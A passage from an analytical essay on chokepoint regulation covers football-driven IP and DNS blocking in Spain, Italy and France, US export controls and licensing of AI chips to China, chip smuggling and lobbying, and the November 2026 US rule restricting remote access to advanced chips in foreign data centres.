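Spanish providers also block numeric addresses, most of them only around match times, under a court order obtained by the football league LaLiga. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* compares connections from Spain and Germany between January and June 2026. Of 9.2 million popular domains, more than 550,000 used an address that a Spanish provider blocked at some point during a match. Blocking 4 to 20 addresses could affect over 400,000 domains in a single hour. The affected domains included the Australian Senate's site and Amnesty International's Irish site, and about 90% were on Cloudflare's network.

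These numbers measure exposure, not lost visits. Some of the domains had addresses that stayed open, and few people in Spain were trying to reach sites such as the Australian Senate's during football matches. Even so, the numbers are hard to reconcile with Balbontin (2025), *Blocking Access to Foreign Pirate Sites*, which urges the US Congress to adopt site blocking and says that experience abroad shows no harm to lawful commerce or free expression. By contrast, Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith (2026), in *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation*, find a substantial risk of unintended harm in the European Union.

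### Public resolvers become the next target

Blocking names at the provider does much less damage to other sites, but it misses anyone who uses a different resolver. *Centrality in the DNS* (Huston, 2026) estimates how many people use each kind of resolver. Online advertisements carry a script that makes each viewer's device look up a unique name, and Huston's servers record which resolver passes the lookup on. About 65% of users rely on a resolver in their own provider's network, and 19% on another in the same country, which often also belongs to their provider. Public resolvers receive lookups from 21.7% of users, including 14.6% for Google and 5.2% for Cloudflare. The shares overlap because many devices use more than one resolver.

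Huston concludes that the resolver market as a whole is not centralized, but among public resolvers alone, Google had a 68.7% share and four companies together had 91.6% (Huston 2024, *DNS Centrality*). A copyright holder who already has orders against a country's providers can therefore close most of the remaining gap with orders against a few more firms. The gain may be smaller than the 21.7% figure suggests, because public resolvers are more common in business networks than in the homes where people watch football.

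In October 2024 Italy extended its blocking duty to resolver and VPN operators, wherever they are based. Google began to comply, but Cloudflare refused and AGCOM fined it €14 million. Everyeye.it's *Non è vero che non sbaglia* reports that Giomi cast the only vote against the fine. On 17 July 2026 an administrative court in Rome rejected Cloudflare's challenges to both the fine and Piracy Shield. Cloudflare called the ruling deeply disappointing and said it would appeal, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*. The company argues that Piracy Shield breaks EU law by letting private parties block lawful content without government supervision or a right of appeal. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a decision on the appeal.

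A French court was more sympathetic to Cloudflare two months later. In April it had ordered the company to use any effective means to block access from France to 21 domains showing Formula 1 and 16 showing MotoGP. Van der Sar reports in *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France* that Cloudflare acted only through its CDN. The broadcaster Canal+ counted three blocked domains in each group, and said that two of the three were back within a week, one through another CDN and one through a copy of the site. Canal+ asked for a penalty of €50,000 per site per day. The judges refused because the order had let Cloudflare choose its method and because Cloudflare was not responsible for sites that moved elsewhere.

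Cloudflare told the court that the design of its resolver does not allow blocking. Google's compliance in Italy shows that a large public resolver can block names, so the obstacle is at least partly Cloudflare's own choice. Cloudflare has a better argument in that its resolver serves people worldwide, so if it enforced every country's list, it would need a way to apply each list only in that country.

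### Predictions for other chokepoints

Site blocking suggests that how much activity leaks past a restriction depends on how much effort the next-best route takes, compared with obeying or giving up. Where users already know an equally good substitute, closing even a very popular route should barely reduce the activity. Removing an AI model from a hosting site should therefore have little effect if anyone can upload it again under another name, much as blocking the Pirate Bay had little effect in 2012. A restriction should reduce the activity more where the remaining routes are slow, expensive or hard to find. A large and lasting fall despite an easy substitute would count against this idea, as would a restriction that closed several good routes and changed nothing.

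Wider blocking will probably also harm more bystanders. The first orders can name a pirate site, but later ones tend to reach shared addresses, public resolvers and VPNs, which carry much lawful traffic. The amount of harm still depends on a country's blocking procedures. For years, France had its media regulator verify each request and limited blocks to a set period, and Sommese and colleagues note few complaints of wrongful blocking there. France has since passed a bill that allows immediate blocking, so it may soon become clear how much the low number of complaints depended on those checks.

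## US export controls on AI chips

The United States has been trying to keep its best AI chips from China since October 2022. A government should find it easier to keep chips from a rival than a court does to block pirated films, because only a few companies know how to run a factory that makes AI chips, while anyone can put up a copy of a pirate site in an afternoon.

### Why chips look governable

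In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for governing AI through its hardware. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but computing power has four properties that make it easier to control.

- It is detectable. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data centre that uses a great deal of electricity.
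- It is excludable. A chip is a physical object, so a seller can refuse to hand it over.
- It is quantifiable. Regulators can measure and verify how much computing power someone has.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. A few companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and the machines that manufacturing requires.

Some of these claims are stronger than others. Large data centres are hard to hide, but export controls have to stop chips in transit, when they are easy to hide. A seller can stop someone from owning a chip but not from renting one in another country. BIS, the US agency in charge of export controls, addressed this gap only in November 2026. The risks that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge include evasion, decoupling (the target country builds its own supply chain) and better algorithms, which let developers do more with fewer chips.

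The concentration is real, however. The table draws mostly on *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and an AI chip is of little use without it.

| Step | Leading firms | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML, the only seller | No commercial supplier |
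| Advanced manufacturing | TSMC, whose most advanced capacity is over 11 times that of its Chinese rivals | SMIC and Huawei make chips about as advanced as TSMC's of 2018 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung about 85%, Micron 15% | CXMT aimed to mass-produce an older generation in 2026 |
| AI chips | Nvidia, which shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to autumn 2025 | Huawei might make 1.2 million to 6 million Ascend chips in 2027 |

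Only Nvidia and Micron are American, so the United States needs some way to control what the other companies sell.

### How American law reaches a Taiwanese factory

That legal tool is the foreign direct product rule. Under the version for AI chips, a company outside the United States needs an American licence if three things are true:

1. The chip is powerful enough to be on the US control list.
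2. Its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology.
3. The chip is going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers.

Almost every advanced chip meets the second condition, because chip factories around the world use machines from the US companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and chip designers use US software. TSMC could in principle ignore the rule, but it would risk losing the machines, software and customers it depends on.

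The United States uses this rule to claim the jurisdiction that Farrell and Newman's theory requires, on the grounds that foreign factories depend on American tools. The claim weakens if those factories come to depend less on those tools. The rule works best when allies cooperate, particularly the Netherlands, which has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

### The rules since 2022

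The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

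A measurable limit is easy to enforce, but it also means chip designers know exactly what to stay under. Nvidia's older A100 chip was just over both limits, so the company slowed the chip's connections, left its processing power alone and sold the result in China as the A800. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection limit with one based on computing power per square millimetre. Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP was only about 2,400, but it had plenty of fast memory, so it was better at running models than its TPP suggested.

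The most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, never took full effect. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, days before leaving office. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with few restrictions on eighteen close allies and caps for most other countries. It also covered some model weights. Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule.

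The rule nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which caused some confusion. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes one example. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' operations in other countries. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether BIS was still enforcing it. At the end of May 2026, BIS replied that it was. Earlier that month, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

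BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass them on, but it exempted many American-owned buyers.

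### Selling the H200 to China

By contrast, the US loosened its policy on direct sales to China. The Trump administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 and more than six times the H20's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, put this into practice. BIS had normally refused licences for such chips, but it now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within those limits, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is just within them. The exporter has to meet several conditions.

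- Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Americans had received a million H200s, for example, Chinese buyers could receive 500,000.
- The sales must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples from each shipment there, to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes.
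- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips over a network.

The volume cap does not put a fixed limit on China's computing power, because it applies to each product separately and rises with American sales. The laboratory test can detect a chip that is more powerful than its licence allows, but it cannot show how the buyer will use the chip.

The rule also treats Chinese companies oddly. BIS will consider licensing an H200 for a company's data centre in Shenzhen, but still presumes it should refuse one for the same company's data centre in Malaysia. This makes some sense if the aim is to stop diversion through other countries, but much less if the aim is to limit Chinese companies' computing power.

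In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish licensing records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates these approvals to the six months from December 2025 and lists 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The US military has designated both as Chinese military companies, but that designation alone does not ban exports to them.

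Far fewer chips arrived, mainly because Beijing held them up. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. A month later, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first chips had arrived, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and some 600,000 were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

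That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figures. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October. If that money had paid for 600,000 chips, they would have cost $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia sold most of them in other quarters or the stockpile is smaller than reported. Kress also said Nvidia had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

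The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export control purposes. Any H200s waiting there had therefore already cleared US export controls, and China was blocking them. Washington's power to block chip sales does not let it make China accept chips, so its offer of H200s gave it less influence than it might have expected.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

Nobody has a good count of smuggled chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they had to rely heavily on press reports and other indirect evidence. Smugglers typically buy through a company in a third country and conceal the final destination.

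Court cases show that the trade exists but don't establish its size. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 4% of the median estimate for a single year. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, but not the company itself, over an alleged scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers.

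The most politically sensitive inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Investigators suspect it of diverting some of them to China, which it denies. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a record of the case updated on 1 December, says instead that neither the Justice Department nor the FBI has confirmed an investigation, and that no public charges had been found.

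Legal sales could easily matter more than smuggling. In six months, BIS approved the sale of 879,000 chips, about six times the median estimate of the number smuggled in all of 2024. If Beijing had let them all in, preventing a year of smuggling would have made little difference by comparison.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Supporters of the controls include the Republican chairmen of two House committees, who said after a classified briefing in April 2026 that controls on chips and chipmaking machines had strengthened America's lead (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). They also accused China of getting around the controls by smuggling, by renting chips abroad and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The public cannot check what the chairmen heard in the briefing, and one of them, Mast, is among the controls' main advocates in Congress.

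Public evidence supports them too. Rhodium Group found that American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. American companies also have more money to spend, so the controls cannot account for the whole gap. Better evidence is that leading Chinese developers have repeatedly named a shortage of computing power as a main obstacle to competing with American companies.

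A shortage of chips has not stopped Chinese companies from building good models. In *Supply chain*, an Atlantic Council brief, Brackett (2026) concludes that export controls have slowed China without handicapping it, and points to the growth of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Rhodium Group likewise found that Chinese companies had narrowed the gap in model quality while the gap in data centres widened. It attributes their progress on models to better algorithms, distillation, smuggling and loopholes in the rules. Some of that progress would continue even under perfect enforcement, because export controls on chips cannot stop companies from improving their algorithms.

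The controls may therefore do more to limit how widely China can use AI than how good its best model is. A developer may need one large cluster to train a model, but serving it to hundreds of millions of people takes far more chips. Beijing wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027, and Rhodium Group thinks the shortage of chips is a serious obstacle to that goal.

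### Have they sped up China's own chip industry?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known critic of the controls, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia wants the sales, but the argument does not depend on its motives. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and the money they spend pays for Nvidia's research. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, that money and effort go to its Chinese rivals.

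Those rivals have grown quickly. IDC, a market research firm, estimated that Chinese companies supplied about 41% of the AI processor cards shipped in China in 2025, compared with Nvidia's 55%. Huawei was the largest of them. Chinese makers of chipmaking machines are growing too. Rhodium Group calculates that sales by the five largest rose by 36% a year over seven quarters from mid-2024, while the Chinese sales of the five largest foreign suppliers fell by 3% a year. Foreign companies still had about three quarters of the Chinese market for these machines.

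Market share can exaggerate China's progress because Nvidia could not sell its best products there. Output is a better guide, although forecasts vary widely. Rhodium Group estimates that Huawei would get parts for about 1.2 million Ascend processors in 2027 if a quarter of China's advanced chipmaking capacity went to AI chips rather than phones and very few of the chips worked. It would get parts for more than 6 million if half the capacity went to AI and half the chips worked. The higher figure is roughly the number of Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped in a year by autumn 2025.

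Even the high forecast would leave a large gap, because Nvidia is expanding and its chips are better. Huawei's main system in Rhodium Group's comparison needs 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's to do the same amount of computing. China has enough power stations to tolerate this, but the extra electricity use makes the chips hard to sell in countries with less power to spare.

Memory could be a tighter limit. The United States has banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, so Huawei will depend on domestic suppliers once its stockpile runs out. CXMT, the Chinese company closest to filling the gap, had not yet shown that it could make this memory in volume when Rhodium Group wrote its study. China's chip factories also rely on foreign companies to service their machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in April 2026 that it had advanced the MATCH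 Act, a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). According to Rhodium Group, the bill would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop supplying spare parts and maintenance for restricted machines, which would gradually fail without them.

It is hard to say how much of this growth the controls caused. China set up its first national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it already wanted independence. But the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy domestic chips. The nearest internet parallel is Russia's certificate authority. The government had offered it for four years before banks adopted it, which they did when foreign suppliers cut them off.

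The events of 2026 weaken Huang's argument. Washington offered to sell the H200, which was better than anything Huawei made in quantity, but Beijing restricted imports to protect its own industry. Selling chips may once have kept Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, but is unlikely to if their government won't let them buy. The controls may have helped persuade Beijing to restrict imports, but removing them would not necessarily change its mind.

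Both sides can therefore be right about different periods. The controls limit China's computing power now but probably bring forward the date when it no longer needs American chips. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive will think the controls worthwhile, while someone more concerned about who supplies the world's chips in 2035 may not. Large-scale Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory would be a sign that the controls will not be useful for much longer.

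### Lobbying, and a share of the revenue

A security rule becomes harder to trust when the government earns money from exceptions to it. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. Critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the administration wanted 25% and collected it as an import tariff. Nvidia brings the chips to the United States from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, pays the tariff and then ships them to China. The American laboratory can also test the chips while they are in the United States.

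A share of the revenue gives the government a reason to approve more licences, though it doesn't make the licences wrong. There are signs of pressure inside BIS to do so. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. ArcaMax reported that when Mast sponsored a bill on chip export licences, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post describing the bill as a restriction on the president's power.

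Nvidia may also have influenced an investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report about an inquiry into Megaspeed, which BIS's parent, the Commerce Department, began in 2024. Unnamed officials told the Times that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited Kessler's permission. The Justice Department later requested the case and took it over. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

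The relationship became a public scandal in November 2026. Huang resigned on the 12th after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom some US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. But *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the FBI does not think the intelligence shows the executive to be a Chinese officer or asset. Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take Huang back, and it did so on 23 November. Occhino also reports that Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project.

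These facts support two accounts of capture. In one, Nvidia won over the officials who were supposed to regulate it. Huang lobbied for months for the H200 decision and got it. The donation also raises suspicion, though nobody has shown that it bought anything. In the other account, the White House gained influence over Nvidia. Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do" (PBS News, *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress as lawmakers move forward*, 2026), and the board itself said it had received input from senior levels of government. *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026) suggests that Nvidia may now be more closely tied to American security policy.

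Neither story explains everything. BIS tightened its rules during the 11 days between Huang's departure and return, and the new licence requirements apply to several of the countries where Nvidia's customers have been building data centres. Congress can also push back. BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026) describes lawmakers of both parties calling for tighter controls after the reinstatement. The licensing figures became public only after a committee chairman intervened, and until then outsiders had no detailed record of what BIS was approving. By contrast, browser makers conduct many of their disputes in public, although their power over certificate authorities is unchecked.

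### China's answer: rare earths and Nexperia

China has responded by using chokepoints of its own. It is the largest refiner of 19 of the 20 minerals that Rhodium Group treats as strategic. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium. It produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which goes into the fibre-optic cables that AI data centres use in large quantities.

In October 2025 China announced a much broader rule resembling the foreign direct product rule. It would have required a Chinese licence to trade magnets, or products containing them, anywhere in the world if as little as 0.1% of their content was Chinese dysprosium or terbium. Nearly all the powerful magnets in electric motors, phones and chipmaking machines contain one of these two rare earths, and China refines almost all the supply. Rhodium Group doubts China could enforce the rule everywhere, but thinks threatening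 a few companies might be enough.

The United States had broadened its own controls at the end of September, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of. The two governments reached a truce about a month later. China postponed its magnet rule for a year, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the ownership rule for the same period.

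Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner, was caught between them. It makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers buy by the billion. The ownership rule covered Nexperia because its owner, Wingtech, was on the American blacklist. The day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government took the power to block Nexperia's decisions, citing serious failures in how the company was run. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the chips the company made in Europe. Within weeks, carmakers were cutting production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China had begun to allow some exports.

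None of these chips was advanced, and in theory many companies could make them. But carmakers could not approve replacements in a few weeks, so a plant doing fairly ordinary work was a chokepoint until they did. Rare earths give China leverage for much longer. Rhodium Group cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open. If the United States cuts off maintenance for China's chip factories, China could respond by restricting magnets, tungsten or molybdenum, all of which makers of chipmaking machines need.

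## Renting restricted chips through the cloud

A company can train a model on AI chips it does not own by renting them by the hour in a distant data centre and using them over a network. This is called remote access. Until November 2026, US export controls kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips but not from renting them in another country.

### Why renting was legal

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 and rented them to a developer in Beijing. The developer sent its code and data to Malaysia over the internet, trained a model for three months and downloaded the finished weights. Nobody would have needed an American licence for any of this. If the developer had bought the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, the exporter would have needed a licence, and BIS would probably have refused it.

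The two cases differ because of what counts as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, traces the distinction to January 2009, when BIS advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS took the same view in 2014. The regulations covered shipping a chip or handing over software, and neither happens when a customer runs a program on someone else's machine.

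This became a political problem in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* that a senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using the same chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began a review and started two lists, one of countries whose black markets move chips into China and one of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The second list was unusual for enforcement staff to compile because remote access broke no law.

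Stanciuc treats Kimi K3 as proof that Chinese developers can access restricted chips legally. The public evidence doesn't prove this, because the official alleged illegal purchases as well as remote use, and it is unclear how much of the model's training depended on either.

### What a cloud provider could do about it

Renting puts a cloud provider between the chip seller and the user, and the provider can learn far more about the user than the seller can. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that governments could give the provider.

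- As a securer, the provider protects its data centres and its customers' models from theft and sabotage.
- As a record keeper, it keeps track of who its customers are and how much computing power they use, and gives officials this information when the law requires it.
- As a verifier, it checks whether customers are really doing what they say.
- As an enforcer, it limits or ends service to customers who break the rules.

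Providers already do much of the first two jobs. They need to know how many chips customers used, and for how long, to bill them. Multiplying these by the chip's speed gives an upper limit on the customer's computing. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can also tell training from everyday use of a model without reading the customer's code or data. Verification would make the provider a chaperone, in Kraakman's terms.

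The United States began with record keeping. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. This requirement came from an order President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 in response to foreign hackers renting American servers. Under a 2023 order by President Biden, the proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting requirement. His own order stayed in force, but BIS does not appear to have finished the identification rule.

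The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would address the problem more directly by letting BIS require licences for remote access itself. The House passed it with support from both parties, but it was still pending in the Senate in August 2026. Stanciuc reported that month that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud contracts without such a law. The Commerce Department had also shelved its own draft rules, including one to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

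### The November 2026 rule

The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely avoids the question of the bureau's power over cloud contracts by regulating the chip. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has been in force since 19 November. It requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip knowing that it will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. BIS decides on licence applications case by case rather than banning these transactions outright.

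Under US export law, a change in an item's user or purpose within one country counts as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move. If the Malaysian company had bought its chips to serve local banks and then rented them to Beijing, it would now need a licence for the change. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even if the owner took no part in the original sale, and even if the chip is inside a foreign-made server.

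Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future purchases because BIS cannot easily recover chips that are already in Malaysia. It is still serious, since an operator that cannot buy Nvidia's next few generations of chips will lose customers to those that can. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also makes contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were lawful. Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore have to worry about past rentals as well as the deadline.

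BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show each user, because it thinks they pose less of a threat. The rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's export classification for model weights, so a developer that trains a model lawfully abroad can still take it home.

### How many chips the limit allows

The rule treats computing power as significant above 12,000,000 TPP, counted across all the chips that the data centre provides to the customers in question. For Nvidia's H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, the sum is:

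12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The H200 has the same TPP and therefore the same limit. Nvidia's B200, one of its Blackwell chips, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,500 × 8 = 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in cabinets of 72, so the limit comes to between four and five cabinets.

This is small beside a leading American data centre, such as the one with 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 2024. A customer could still train a useful model within the limit, because the rule caps the chips' combined speed, measured in TPP, but not how long the customer may use them. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. On 760 such chips, the same run would take about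 3,700 hours, or five months. V3 was among the best open models of its time but is far behind the best models of late 2026. A developer below the limit could therefore repeat older work but would struggle to keep up with the leading developers.

The outcome for a Chinese company now depends on where the chips are, who owns them and how many it wants.

| How the company gets H200s | Licence needed for this use? | BIS's approach |
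|---|---|---|
| Buys them for a data centre in China | Yes | Case by case |
| Buys them for its own data centre in Malaysia | Yes | Presumes refusal |
| Rents 1,000 from a Malaysian company's data centre | Yes | Case by case |
| Rents 700 from a Malaysian company's data centre | No | None |

Treating renting more leniently than owning makes some sense. A cloud provider can cut off a customer who breaks the licence conditions, but nobody can do much about a chip the customer already owns.

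### What a provider can know about its customers

The rule applies only to those who know what the chips are for, but US export law defines knowledge broadly. It includes being aware that a particular use is highly probable, and a company that deliberately avoids finding out can count as knowing. BIS also requires data centres and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

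A cloud provider can easily identify a Chinese customer that is honest about who it is, but a dishonest one can rent through a new company in Singapore whose registered owner is a lawyer, or through a reseller that buys computing time in bulk. The provider then has to trace ownership through several countries' company registers, some of which are closed to the public. HARICA, the Greek certificate authority, protested that it was not competent to decide which Russian banks fell under sanctions. A cloud provider faces a similar task and stands to lose more money by turning the customer away.

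The location of a company's headquarters is also an imperfect guide to the danger it poses. If Chinese engineers found a company and actually run it from Singapore, it is not Chinese under this test, even if it works closely with developers in Beijing. The test also covers a Chinese company's German subsidiary that trains models only for German hospitals. Some companies have a reason to move their headquarters because of the test, and they could do so faster than BIS can revise the rule.

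The exemption for recommender systems adds a harder problem, because the provider has to know what the customer is computing. Telling training from everyday use would not be enough, since companies train recommender systems as well as language models. A social media company could rent 5,000 chips to choose videos and use them for a language model at night. The provider might notice a change in the traffic between chips, but only if it were looking. The exemption relies most on the verifier, one of the four roles that Heim and colleagues describe, and a provider does not fill that role if it takes the customer's word for what the chips are running.

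### Staying below the limit

The rule adds up the chips in linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid the licence requirement by splitting its order among them. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If one operator provides 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, the total is 900 × 15,800, or about 14.2 million TPP, and the operator needs a licence. Three unconnected operators could each provide 300 H100s without a licence, because each would be at only about 4.7 million TPP.

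BIS wants to restrict both training and running advanced models, but splitting orders to stay below the limit works better for running them. Chips that train one large model exchange data constantly, so scattering them across unconnected sites slows training badly, although researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. A finished model can run at many separate sites because each can hold a full copy and serve its own users.

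The limit should still make large-scale renting much harder. A company that wanted the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need separate contracts with at least 132 unconnected data centres, and would have to rely on none of them sharing information about their customers. British film pirates gave up more often when the alternatives became harder to use, and Chinese developers may likewise give up renting if it is easier to buy chips under licence or use Huawei's. If rentals fell only modestly and most of the remaining orders were just under 12,000,000 TPP, that would suggest that splitting orders was easier than it looks.

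It also matters whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. Ten customers with 200 H100s each would be well below the limit if BIS counted them separately, but their total would be more than two and a half times the limit if BIS counted them together. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be key subjects of public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

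The rule applies when chips leave the United States or change use abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. This gap seems deliberate. American officials can at least inspect data centres there and order their owners to cut off a customer, but they would first need to know who the customers are. The unfinished 2024 proposal was meant to give them that information.

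### Malaysia wants a list of importers

The other main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the exemption depends on monthly reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore import chips without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. The American company still needs the rule's other licence to serve Chinese customers above the limit. Chrome's rules gave large American certificate authorities a similar advantage over small European ones, though perhaps less deliberately.

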